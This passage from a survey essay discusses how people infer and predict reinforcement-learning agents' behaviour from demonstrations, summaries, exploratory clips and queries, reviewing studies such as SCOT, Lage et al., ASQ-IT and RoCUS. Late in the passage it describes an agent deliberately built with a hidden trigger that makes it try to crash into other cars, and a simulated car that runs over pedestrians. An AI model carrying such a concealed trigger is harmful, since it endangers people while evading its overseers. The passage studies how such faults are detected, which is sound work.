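The remaining ambiguity is more troublesome. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the rewards that fit a policy its *feasible set* and notes that this set contains many rewards even when the model allows for an agent that acts partly at random. Identifying the exact reward takes outside knowledge. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it would be enough, for example, to know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state,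 but someone who has only watched the machine can't know this.

More demonstrations don't help the viewer separate two features that always occur together, as moving right and moving towards the coin did in CoinRun's training levels. Every inequality from the demonstrations then contains the two weights only as a sum, w_right + w_coin, so more of these levels can constrain the sum but not how it is split between the two weights.

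### Unknown features and difficult planning

In the mud calculation, the viewer was assumed to know what the robot's reward depended on. Lee and colleagues used a tutorial to teach their participants which events earned or lost points in each game. A viewer who doesn't know about a feature will explain its effects with the features they do know. Suppose the robot takes 2 extra steps to pass a charging point worth 3.5 points, and it loses no points for crossing mud. A viewer who doesn't know about charging may see only that the robot went around some mud, and conclude that crossing it loses at least 2 points.

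Huang and colleagues, and Brown and Niekum, note that a weighted sum of features can represent any reward function, because the features can be as complicated as necessary. This is mathematically correct but doesn't help a viewer who has to know the features. For example, any policy is optimal for a reward with a single feature, "took the action that this network would take", and a weight of 1. To use that reward, the viewer would already have to know the whole policy. Inferring the reward saves effort only if the reward is simple in terms that the viewer understands.

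Knowing the weights isn't enough either, because the viewer still has to plan. Comparing two routes around a muddy square is easy, but finding the best route past a dozen muddy patches, a charging point and a skateboard is much harder. Psychologists cited by Lee and colleagues estimate that people can consider at most about four variables at once. Hardly anyone could work out the best movement of a robot arm with seven joints in their head. A computer could do the planning, but if it can simulate the situation well enough to plan, it could usually run the real policy in that simulation and show what happens.

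### When the policy follows no simple reward

All the half-spaces assume that the robot's choices are optimal. Suppose the robot once takes 6 extra steps around a single muddy square because its training was imperfect. The viewer should conclude that crossing a muddy square is at least as bad as taking 6 extra steps. If they have also seen the robot cross one to save 4 steps, no penalty for mud fits both runs, as long as steps are also penalized. A mistaken detour of only 4 extra steps would be worse in one respect, because it would fit the other run and the viewer would wrongly conclude that crossing a muddy square is exactly as bad as taking 4 extra steps.

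Brown and Niekum's guarantee for SCOT assumes error-free demonstrations. Less strict models, such as the particle filter, can tolerate occasional mistakes, but they treat them as random deviations from pursuing a goal. A learned network's mistakes may be systematic. For example, the network might take the long way around every time the mud is on its left.

A high-capacity network may meet none of the conditions. It may respond to features of a camera image that no person would think of, and it may be close to optimal only in states that were common in training. A viewer who assumes a simple reward will still find one that fits the clips. The range of weights that fit may even be very narrow, which means that the remaining rewards are similar, but the network may not follow any of them.

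Suppose one delivery robot takes the route with the lowest total penalty on every floor, with a penalty of 3 for mud. A second robot does the same on familiar floors but stands still when mud forms a pattern it never met in training, much as the agents in Amidar did on altered boards. Because their runs on familiar floors are identical, SCOT would choose the same demonstrations for both. The viewer would then infer the same mud penalty for both robots and be wrong about how the second behaves on unfamiliar floors.

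The approach can still be useful for neural networks. Brown and Young's maze agents showed that some networks behave roughly as if they had a simple reward, even in choices they weren't trained on. Developers can check whether a particular network does this before they teach anyone its goal. They can fit reward weights to some of the network's runs, calculate the best routes under those weights on other floors, including strange ones, and count how often the network takes a different route. If it rarely does, the weights are worth teaching, at least for floors like those tested. If it often does, choosing better demonstrations will only teach people the wrong policy with fewer examples.

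## How do people extend what they have watched to new states?

SCOT chooses examples for a viewer who infers the robot's goal, but people may instead copy the action from the most similar example. Whoever picks the examples can't control which method people use.

### Matching charts and heading for blue tiles

Lage and colleagues made summaries for both kinds of viewer and tested them on 147 people. Their algorithm for an *imitating* viewer, who copies from similar examples, built a summary one state at a time, each time adding the state that left an imitating program with the fewest mistakes on states outside the summary. They used a version of SCOT for a *goal-inferring* viewer.

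Each participant saw one summary for one of two tasks. In the first, an agent treated simulated HIV patients with either of two drugs, both or neither. The summary contained 12 charts, each with six bars showing a patient's blood measurements and the agent's treatment above them. In the second, an agent moved around a 9-by-9 grid of tiles in five colours, with each colour worth a different number of points, and the summary showed 24 of its actions. Summaries for viewers expected to imitate the agent contained separate states, while those for viewers expected to infer its goals contained short runs of states. Participants then predicted nine more actions and described how they had made their predictions.

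The table gives the share of correct predictions, both for people and for programs that received the same summaries and the same nine questions.

| Task and intended viewer | People | Imitating program | Goal-inferring program | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, imitating | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| HIV, goal-inferring | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Grid, imitating | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
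| Grid, goal-inferring | 0.37 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

In the HIV task, 78% of people said they looked for similar charts, and only one described what a treatment was for. The summary designed for people who imitate what they have watched therefore suited most of them, and they did significantly better with it (p < 0.001).

The advantage may be smaller in general than on these nine questions, because Lage and colleagues deliberately chose summaries and questions for which the match mattered. Over all the states outside the summaries, the imitating program got 0.89 right with its own summary and 0.76 with the other one, a much narrower gap than the 0.67 against 0.33 on the nine questions.

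On the grid, the choice of summary made no difference. About 27% of people described a goal, usually reaching the nearest blue tile and stopping there. Another 15% described some form of imitation, and the rest were too vague to classify. People who described a goal got 0.66 right, and those who described imitation got 0.27. The overall average was 0.37 or 0.38, which implies that the vague majority also averaged about 0.27. The overall average therefore represents few participants, since roughly a quarter understood the agent fairly well and most of the others did little better than guessing.

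People wrote their descriptions after making their predictions, so the scores don't prove that thinking about goals led to better predictions. Some participants may have been more attentive, which would have helped them both spot the goal and predict the actions.

Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate more in unfamiliar domains. The disguised names in the HIV task probably contributed, since it's hard to infer what a doctor wants without knowing whether a tall bar is good or bad. One participant complained about this. A doctor looking at the real labels might well have reasoned about goals, so the 78% doesn't establish how people understand medical policies.

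### Similar in what way?

Even people who reasoned in the right way fell well short of the matching program, both in the HIV task and on the grid.

The programs had an advantage over people because Lage and colleagues gave the programs suitable features to compare, such as the six blood measurements or the tile colours. People had to choose their own. In the HIV task, some looked at the height of each bar, others at which bars were taller than which, and others at the outline of the whole chart. Two charts can have the same outline at very different heights, so people who looked at different features could match the same patient to different examples.

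The instructions for the grid said that the agent navigated only by colour, but some people thought it was trying to reach the centre of the screen. Others copied the direction of most arrows in the same column, and one person avoided letting the arrows cross.

A viewer of the delivery robot has the same problem. Suppose a clip shows the loaded robot going up because there is mud on its right. A viewer who compares squares by position will expect it to go up from the neighbouring square too, even if the way right is clear. A viewer who compares squares by surroundings will expect it to go up from a square at the far end of the floor that also has mud on its right. Both viewers imitate the same clip but learn different policies from it.

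People's own features sometimes help them generalize. On the grid, people did better than the programs, which scored only 0.11 and 0.22 with summaries meant for the other kind of viewer. A goal-inferring program could infer little from 24 scattered actions, but a person could see an agent stop on a blue tile and guess how it would act elsewhere.

In their Ms. Pac-Man study, Towers and colleagues tried showing viewers which features the network uses. Their images highlighted what most influenced the agent's next action, but people identified the agent's goal no more often than they would have by guessing. For each of the four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues think people and the network disagreed about which features matter for which goal. This is plausible, but the popular wrong answers are weak evidence for it, because if everyone had guessed at random, the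 most popular answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about 32% of the time.

### Expecting the agent to act like a person

A viewer who looks for an agent's goal also needs to consider the right one. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents had learned to lose a life as quickly as possible, which most people would not expect of a game-playing program. Each of the four goals was correct in 100 of the 400 cases, but people who had only a description of the agent's next action chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times.

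Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agents were trying to survive or eat dots. But a preference for sensible goals can't be the whole explanation, because hunting ghosts is also a sensible goal and people chose it even less often than losing.

The clips from training partly corrected these expectations. With a clip, people recognised the agent whose goal was to lose in 45 of 100 cases, but they still took it for a ghost hunter in 28 and a survivor in 21. They recognised the ghost hunter most often, at 69.3%, and the dot eater least often, at 40.5%, frequently mistaking the dot eater for the ghost hunter. Clips work less well when two goals lead to similar play.

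*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) measured what people expect of a machine when they have seen none of its choices. In the study, 300 people worked through nine economic problems, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet or to give to a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for coming close. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices.

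He and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × machine's bias

The *bias* is the difference between the machine's choice and the average human choice. A viewer with ρ = 0 and r = 1 predicts the machine perfectly. A higher ρ means that viewers project more of their own choice onto the machine, and a lower r means that they account for less of the bias. Suppose people bet 50 tokens on average, the machine bets 90, ρ is 0.3 and r is 0.25. Someone who would bet 80 then predicts 24 + 35 + 10 = 69, while someone who would bet 20 predicts 51. Both predictions are far too low, and they differ even though the two people have the same information about the machine.

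People who used such systems more were no more accurate, and He and colleagues found no evidence that they projected themselves much less. A second group of 300 people, who predicted other participants' choices instead, projected themselves about as much but were considerably more accurate. Starting from oneself is a reasonable way to predict another person but works less well for a machine. Viewers of a policy summary may predict this way in every state that the summary leaves out.

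### Generalising from one answer to another

Some of the most detailed evidence on how people extend a single example comes from studies of language models. These models answer questions instead of controlling a robot, but a user who has seen a few answers faces a similar problem in judging how the model would respond to a new question.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from a language model's answer on one question to its likely performance on another. In each example, a participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and puzzles about swapping places in a football team.

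For most random pairs of questions, people who saw the answer to one didn't revise their estimate for the other. They didn't use an answer about a television comedy, for instance, to judge arithmetic. This caution is sensible, but it means most examples teach viewers nothing about most other cases. The researchers had to search for pairs that did change people's estimates, and used BERT, a small language model, to predict them.

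Given one pair that had changed most respondents' beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the first answer was correct was right 60% of the time. So people's generalisations follow patterns that someone choosing examples could in principle take into account.

The patterns don't necessarily match how the machine behaves, though. Llama-2, a language model from 2023, correctly tracked the positions of players in one football puzzle and failed on another with almost the same wording. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second right.

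When people generalize from what they have seen, they can get worse results from a more capable model. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user may conclude that the second model can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

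They looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. When correct and incorrect answers counted equally, people's estimated beliefs fitted GPT-4 best. When incorrect answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last. But the scores in that comparison ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the beliefs were BERT's predictions, so this is only weak evidence that capable models invite overconfidence. The models are also several generations old.

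### Hard for a person, hard for a machine?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people's expectations go wrong because they judge machines as they judge other people, by what is difficult for humans. We normally judge a person's ability partly by the difficulty of the tasks they pass or fail. Failing an easy sum suggests that someone is bad at maths, and solving a hard one suggests that they are good at it.

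One study used 414 school maths problems to test whether people expect an AI to struggle with the same problems as humans. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success was not correlated with how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, although the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a human's performance. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

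In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw the result each time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both the easy and hard sets, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, so it was best to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Afterwards, 34% of participants chose the AI for both sets when it had a name and answered in a human-like way, compared with 15% when the researchers had presented it as a "black box" (p = 0.016).

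This mistake lowered performance only slightly in the experiment. With ten problems of each kind, the best division of work solves 14.4 on average, and giving everything to the AI solves 13.2. For policy summaries, it matters more that 60 decisions with feedback didn't remove the mistake, while changing how the researchers described the machine reduced it by more than half.

People watching a robot could easily make the same mistake. In LIBERO-Plus, modest changes that would hardly bother a person, such as a different camera angle, made robot policies fail most of the time. So someone who sees an arm steer between obstacles might assume it can also pick up a cup in plain view, and be wrong.

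A strange failure can also mislead people in the other direction. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some mistakes were understandable, like answering a question about car seat brands with advice on where to install the seat. Others were equally useless but odder, like recommending baby food. The odd mistakes reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones, and fewer people then wanted to use it (39% versus 49%), even though most of its answers were very useful.

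*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites earlier research on automation in which users gave visible failures too much weight relative to successes. Vafa and colleagues similarly estimated that people had a 46% chance of revising their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. That difference alone isn't a mistake, because a failure is more informative than a success when a machine usually succeeds. Whether viewers overreact to one bad clip depends on the machine. The CoinRun agent that kept jumping at a wall gave viewers good reason to strongly doubt that it was seeking coins, but not that it could get past obstacles.

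### Making viewers explain themselves

If viewers form wrong beliefs, exposing and correcting them might help. Narayan tried two exercises that teachers use in classrooms. All 39 participants learned the policies of two robots on grids, with the lessons and feedback that Lee and colleagues had developed. The control group predicted the robot's path on new grids. A second group also explained each prediction in writing. A third group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then supplied and explained the right one. The wrong paths were based on common mistakes by Lee and colleagues' participants, such as cutting through mud as if a muddy square carried a smaller penalty than two steps.

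Neither exercise had a significant effect on the number of correct paths or on regret, immediately or in the delayed test. Narayan suggests that both exercises helped people retain what they had learned, because the average number of correct paths rose between the two tests in those groups and fell in the control group. But that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.59). Only 30 people returned for the second test, including just 8 of the 13 who had explained their own predictions, and those who returned may have been the most motivated. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

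Two people sorted 363 of the participants' explanations by the kind of reasoning they expressed. Of the 25 participants who had to give explanations, 15 mostly discussed rewards and penalties, such as whether a detour to a charging point was worth the extra steps. Only 2 mostly referred back to the demonstrations, 4 restated the task, 3 commented on how confused or confident they were, and 1 fitted none of these groups. Those who mostly discussed rewards and penalties predicted the robot's paths better than nearly all the other groups.

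Narayan takes this as support for assuming that people infer rewards. It does support that assumption for small grids with a destination and visible obstacles, but the lessons were designed to teach trade-offs between costs, which probably encouraged people to think about them. With only two imitators, the comparison of scores is also very weak evidence. The balance between inferring rewards and imitating can be very different when viewers can't tell what a good outcome looks like, as in Lage and colleagues' HIV task.

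### Effort and memory

Some wrong predictions are guesses that aren't based on any theory of the agent. Several participants in Lage and colleagues' study admitted to guessing, and one wrote "I basically gave up". Some explanations Narayan collected were very short or made no sense. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people who took longer tended to get more answers right, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.325), and nobody got more than 9 of the 16 questions right. Lack of effort probably lowered the scores in all these studies of paid online participants, though it's hard to say by how much, and a passenger whose safety depended on the answer would presumably try harder.

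People can also stop thinking too early because they feel sure. With the descriptions of the next action, participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were right. Correct answers took somewhat longer than incorrect ones with these descriptions, but not with the other three kinds of explanation. In pilot tests, Narayan noticed that people often found a test more informative when it confirmed what they already believed, so they may not look for examples that would correct those beliefs.

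Forgetting explains less than one might expect. In Lage and colleagues' study, participants could see the summary while they answered the questions, yet they still did far worse than the programs. In Narayan's study, the second test, about a day later, gave no clear sign that people had forgotten much. But the summaries and lessons were short, and someone who works with a robot for months might have to remember a lesson they rarely use.

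The grid scores give a rough estimate of how much accuracy people lose by using the wrong model of the agent. People who saw the summary for goal-inferring viewers got 0.37 right, and the program got 1.00. If everyone had done as well as those who described a goal, the average would have been 0.66, which would close a little under half of the gap. The rest of the gap must come from wrong features, imperfect planning and carelessness. This estimate probably overstates the effect of goal inference, since the people who found the goal may also have been the most careful.

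A better experiment could separate these causes by telling one group the agent's goal, telling another which features it uses, and paying a third more for correct answers, then seeing which group improves most. The result would show whether viewers need different examples, better labels or just more time.

Thinking about rewards also worked well in these grids because the agents did act optimally for their rewards. Lage and colleagues' grid agent followed the best policy for its five colour values, and Narayan's robots always took an optimal path. Neither study tested viewers on a neural network whose behaviour fits a simple reward only in familiar states.

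## Does it help to show unusual states, or to let viewers ask for their own?

If a robot always starts in the same room and goes straight to its goal, no selection of its ordinary runs can show how it behaves in the other rooms. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tried leading the agent somewhere unusual before the clip begins. They then tested viewers on neural networks that worked well from one room of a small grid and badly from others. This makes their study an unusually direct test of whether different clips can show viewers what ordinary runs leave out.

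### Leading the agent off its usual path

Their method has four steps:

1. The policy runs as usual in its training environment, and the researchers pause it at a random moment.
2. A second policy, the explorer, takes over the agent and moves it for a fixed number of steps.
3. The original policy takes control again and continues to the end of the run.
4. Viewers watch what the original policy does from the point where the explorer stopped.

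The explorer uses only actions the agent could take, so every state it finds is reachable, at least in the training environment. A simulator could instead place the agent in a random state, but some of those states might be impossible.

Ideally, the explorer would stop in each state about as often as the machine will start there in use. The clips would then be a fair sample of how the machine will behave, provided the environment works the same way in the clips and in use. Nobody knows those future starting states exactly, so Frost and colleagues aimed to make every reachable state equally likely. Someone who expected only mild changes could keep the explorer close to the states seen in training.

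The explorer was a hand-written program that picked a reachable state at random and walked to it. The study could therefore test whether varied clips help people without also testing whether a machine can learn to explore well. But this leaves out a difficult part of the method, because such an explorer is harder to write for a robot arm. Ten random states also cover a much larger share of the possible situations on a small grid than on a road.

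### Ordinary runs can leave viewers worse than guessing

Frost and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person watched ten clips of a policy on a grid of four connected rooms, then answered ten questions. One group saw random runs from the policy's usual starting room. Another saw runs from the same room that contained critical states, identified by their low entropy. A third group saw exploratory runs.

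In the first task, the agent began in another room, where it usually failed. People saw three videos of what might happen next and had to pick the one the real policy had produced. The other two videos showed policies that Frost and colleagues had designed by hand. One policy always reached the goal, and the other failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, with different participants, people predicted whether a policy would reach the goal from a given state.

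| Clips shown | Picked the true continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Exploratory runs | 36% | 69% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

People who know nothing about a policy should pick the right video out of three about a third of the time. A score of 4% means nearly all of them held the same wrong belief. They had probably watched the agent reach its goal repeatedly, and one of the videos showed it doing so from the new room too. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere. Anyone who assumed this would choose the successful video and be wrong whenever the real agent failed. More clips from the usual room could only have strengthened that belief.

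Frost and colleagues describe these viewers as actively misled by the clips. That may be right, but no group answered the questions without watching any. People may expect a machine to be competent before they see it do anything, in which case the clips merely failed to correct that expectation.

Viewers who saw exploratory runs did significantly better than the other two groups, although each group had only ten people. However, their average score of 36% was barely better than guessing, even though they had relevant evidence. If the rooms are equally large, ten random starting points include two or three in the test room on average, and miss it completely only about 6% of the time. Individual scores could also have varied widely. If a third of the group had understood the agent perfectly and the rest had done as badly as those who saw random runs, the average would still have been 36%.

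The second task used two policies, one that succeeded only from the top-left room and one that succeeded only from the bottom-right. The groups had 17 to 21 people each, and the differences between them weren't significant. If the questions covered the four rooms evenly, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right about 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups. Exploratory clips may have shown people that the agent sometimes fails, but not helped them remember where.

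Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021), a team that includes researchers from both earlier studies, bring exploratory and critical states together in *Explaining robot policies*. They conclude that critical states help people understand a policy more quickly when there are many possible states, and that exploratory states are more effective when the states in use differ from those in training. This division is sensible, but the second conclusion seems stronger than the grid results support. In those results, exploratory runs helped with one of two tasks, and only brought people up to the level of guessing.

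### Which changes can exploratory runs prepare people for?

Frost and colleagues distinguish five ways the environment may change between training and use. The examples here apply them to the delivery robot.

| Change | Example | Would exploratory runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| A. A new but reachable start | Someone sets the robot down in the next room | Yes in principle, and the experiment tested this case |
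| B. An unreachable start | Someone sets it down in a room that stayed locked during training | Unlikely |
| C. An unreachable state that looks familiar to the policy | Part of a wall is missing, but the robot hardly registers the difference | They should |
| D. Movement works differently everywhere | The wheels slip on every square | Unlikely |
| E. Movement works differently in a few places | The robot slides across one wet patch | They should, once the robot has left the patch |

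In case E, the clips can only show what the robot does after it ends up somewhere unusual, not that it will slide.

Case C depends on how the network responds to a small difference, which nobody can tell by looking at the scene. The Amidar agents, for example, played far worse on boards that a person would consider almost identical to the normal one.

An explorer can also change only what the agent's own actions can change. It can move the delivery robot into a corner, but it can't rearrange the mud or move the camera, so exploratory runs wouldn't have revealed how badly the robot arms in LIBERO-Plus perform when the camera angle changes.

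### Generating states to order

A program can search for states with a specified property instead of exploring until it finds something interesting. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this for agents that play games from screen images. They first trained an image model on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to compress each frame into a hundred numbers and redraw it from them. They then adjusted those numbers step by step until the redrawn image produced the response they wanted in the agent, such as a low expected reward for every action or a large gap in expected reward between its best and worst actions. Without the image model, the same search produced meaningless patterns that no game would display.

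For each action in Seaquest, a game about a submarine, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for images in which the agent gave that action a high value. Many of the images showed the submarine almost out of oxygen. Surfacing is the only sensible action then, but such images appeared for all the other actions too. This suggested that the agent hadn't learned to surface for air, and further runs confirmed that it mostly died by suffocation. The researchers concede that a patient person could have found this problem in the 10,000 frames, but a handful of generated images made it much quicker to find.

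In their driving experiment, they trained a car in a simulation where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe. They then generated situations in which the car expected a low reward. These included red lights and other cars but nobody about to be hit, so they suspected that the car had not learned that hitting people is bad. When they tested it with pedestrians who crossed while looking at their phones, the car ran the pedestrians over.

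The lack of images showing a person in front of the car could reflect a gap in the image model rather than in the car's training. The model had learned from the car's own driving among careful pedestrians, so it may have had difficulty drawing such a scene. Rupprecht and colleagues could settle the question only because they built the second environment and tried it.

They also measured whether the images were new. In 73% of them, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from the closest training frame. But a different background can change thousands of pixels without changing the situation, while the ball in Pong, which decides the game, takes up only a few. They therefore gave extra weight to the parts of a frame that influence the agent when training the image model.

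To check how much the redrawn images lose, they let agents play while seeing only those images. In Pong, the agent scored 14 with both real and redrawn images, but −8 when a standard image model did the redrawing. In Q*bert, the score fell from 64 with real images to 31 with redrawn ones. An agent's response to a generated image is weak evidence about its real behaviour if the image leaves out something the agent relies on.

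Frost and colleagues also object that a generated state may be unreachable. A viewer can't easily tell whether a strange image shows a rare danger or a situation that the game's rules forbid. Restricting the search to reachable states avoids wasted clips, but what counts as reachable depends on the environment. For example, people step in front of cars every day on real roads, though this never happened in the training simulation.

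### Likely states with a chosen behaviour

Another way to avoid absurd states is to say in advance how likely each situation is. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, developed this approach for image classifiers. The user supplies a distribution of images, p(x), and a target for the classifier's confidence. The program then draws images with probability proportional to

p(x) × (how closely the classifier's confidence matches the target)

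so that an image has to be both plausible and relevant. In a set of computer-drawn scenes, the program found one containing only cylinders and cubes in which the classifier was 97.1% confident there was a sphere. When Booth and colleagues removed one small red cylinder, its confidence fell to 0.1%.

The method can find mistakes that an ordinary set of test images doesn't reveal. None of the 15,000 test scenes led the classifier to report two cylinders confidently and wrongly, but the program generated some that did. Users can also add new kinds of objects to the distribution. When Booth and colleagues added cones and removed cubes, they found scenes in which the classifier confidently mistook cones for cubes. However, someone had to think of adding cones. The researchers warn that a system may have defects even when users find no bad examples, and that users might then trust the system too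 much.

*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from images to robots. The user supplies a distribution of tasks, such as obstacle layouts, and a measure of behaviour, such as how jerky the movement is. The program starts from one task, changes it slightly, simulates the robot, and keeps or rejects the change. It is more likely to keep changes that make the task more common or the behaviour more pronounced. After many repetitions, the tasks it has passed through form a sample that balances how common the tasks are against how pronounced the behaviour is.

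Suppose a tester wants to see where the delivery robot makes long detours. The program converts each detour into a score,

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z says how many standard deviations the detour is above average. It then weights each floor by its frequency times exp(−(1 − β)²/2σ²). A small σ makes it insist on extreme behaviour. With σ = 0.1, three kinds of floor would appear this often:

| Floor | Extra steps | Share of ordinary runs | Share of RoCUS's samples |
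|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dry | 0 | 89.9% | Almost 0% |
| Mud across the main corridor | 10 | 10% | 98.9% |
| Half the floor flooded | 30 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Ten ordinary runs would include about one with a muddy corridor. The ten longest detours out of 100,000 runs would almost certainly all be caused by floods. Ten of RoCUS's samples would nearly all show the muddy corridor, which is what someone working on that floor most needs to know about.

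Zhou and colleagues make the same argument with a car that swerves violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. A tester in New York would learn more from its milder swerves around pedestrians. But the balance works less well for viewers who worry about rare disasters. In the delivery example, a set of ten samples would include a flooded floor only about 11% of the time. To see floods more often, a tester would have to lower σ or make them more common in the distribution.

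In one of their experiments, they asked which obstacle layouts led a simulated robot to cross an arena in a nearly straight path. For one conventional controller, obstacles were slightly more common at both ends of the open route, an artefact of its formulas that would have been hard to notice in a few random runs. They also used the method to find and correct a badly chosen setting in a controller. These findings are useful to engineers, but they are only indirect evidence that someone less expert would learn to predict the robot from the same clips.

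### Letting viewers ask for clips

All these methods still leave it to a researcher to decide what is worth showing. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let the viewer decide. Their system has a menu for describing how a clip should begin, how it should end and what should happen in between. On a simulated highway, a viewer could ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car, stays behind a car throughout and ends in lane 4. The system translates this into a formula,

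lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame" and U means "until". It then searches a library of recorded runs for matching stretches, which takes about a fifth of a second. The highway menu allows 30,000 different queries, and a similar menu for the game Frogger allows almost 11 billion.

Amitai and colleagues first let people write requests in their own words, but many requests, such as one about the frog taking time before it jumps, were too vague for a formal search. Menus solved this problem but limited what people could ask. A domain expert has to choose the available terms and write a program that recognises each one in the recordings.

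People without training in logic could generally use the result. Amitai and colleagues analysed the answers of 38 people who matched queries to videos or descriptions. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, but about 90% of people were right on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

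### Finding what sets off a fault

A second study tested whether asking for clips helps people find a fault. Amitai and colleagues built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen. From then on, it followed a different policy and tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken an AI course tried to work out what triggered the change. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that picks moments when the agent's choice of action matters a lot.

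The students first watched two videos of the fault and wrote down possible triggers. They then used their system to test these ideas and gave a final answer. An answer earned 3 points for exactly the right trigger, 1 for a partly right one and 0 for an unrelated one. A list that included the right trigger among others earned 2, but only at the first stage.

| System | Students | Average score before | Average score after | Exactly right at the end |
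|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The numbers are too small to show that asking questions works better, even though the difference looks clear. If both systems were equally good, a split at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would occur about 32% of the time. The students who used HIGHLIGHTS also started with better ideas, so they had less room to improve. Those who had earned 2 points by listing several triggers had to choose one, and would drop to 1 point or less if they chose wrongly.

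How the students worked is more informative. Three of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips thought of the right trigger but then gave it up for a vaguer one. They couldn't request the situation they wanted to check, and the clips often began too late to include the trigger. One student explained that even a hundred more videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help rule out an idea.

One student using ASQ-IT suspected the right trigger and asked to see it. The student then asked for clips with a car below but in any lane, and finally checked whether lane 2 alone was enough. Two of these queries could have proved the student wrong. Narayan noticed a preference for confirming evidence, so a system that makes it easy to look for counterexamples could be useful, even if viewers need some encouragement to look for them.

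The experiment favoured ASQ-IT in that the fault depended on the lane and the position of another car, both of which were on the menu. A real network might fail because of glare on the camera or an unusual combination of speeds, and no menu would list every possible cause. Three of the eight students who used ASQ-IT suggested causes that weren't in the examples, such as speed, but they couldn't test speed directly because the menu had no entry for it.

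Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overall impression and then using queries to investigate. This seems sensible, since people who have seen nothing yet will hardly know what to ask. They also think a fixed summary may be better when people need only a general understanding.

### Asking when, why not and what next

Viewers may want a general answer instead of more clips. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes a system that answers three types of question about a team of robots: when certain robots do a task, why they don't do it under given conditions, and what happens afterward. The robots act separately and see only their surroundings, so it's often unclear which task has to come first.

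The system simulates 100 episodes and draws a diagram of each, with an arrow from one task to another if the first had to precede the second. To answer a "when" question, it finds the shortest combination of conditions that separates the points where the robots did the task from those where they didn't, then puts the result into words. If the diagrams show that the robots did task A before task C, the answer is that A must be complete. If they don't show the order of B and C, the answer is that B may need to be complete.

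Twenty-one people answered two questions of each type with these explanations and two with a simpler method that left out the "may" conditions. They did significantly better with the full explanations on all three types, by more than two standard deviations. They also rated them higher for understanding, trust and five other qualities. In a separate test with 20 people, diagrams converted into tables and rules raised the average from 3.1 to 4.25 correct answers out of 6.

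These results are weaker evidence about prediction. In one example, the explanation lists the tasks that will or may come after a robot checks the stairs, and people have to tick every task that could follow. Anyone who reads the list carefully can answer without understanding the robots. People using the simpler method weren't given the "may" conditions, so they could only have answered some questions correctly by guessing. The participants also read answers to prepared queries, so the study doesn't show whether they would have thought of useful questions themselves.

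The answers can become unusable in larger settings. For a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, one "when" explanation listed 153 conditions that might matter and none that definitely did. The explanation accurately describes how loosely the robots coordinate, but few people could act on it.

### Questions about states that nobody recorded

The CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin was always on the right in training. A good test of each of these systems is whether a viewer could have used it to discover this before the coin moved.

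| Method | Could it show the agent running past a coin? |
|---|---|
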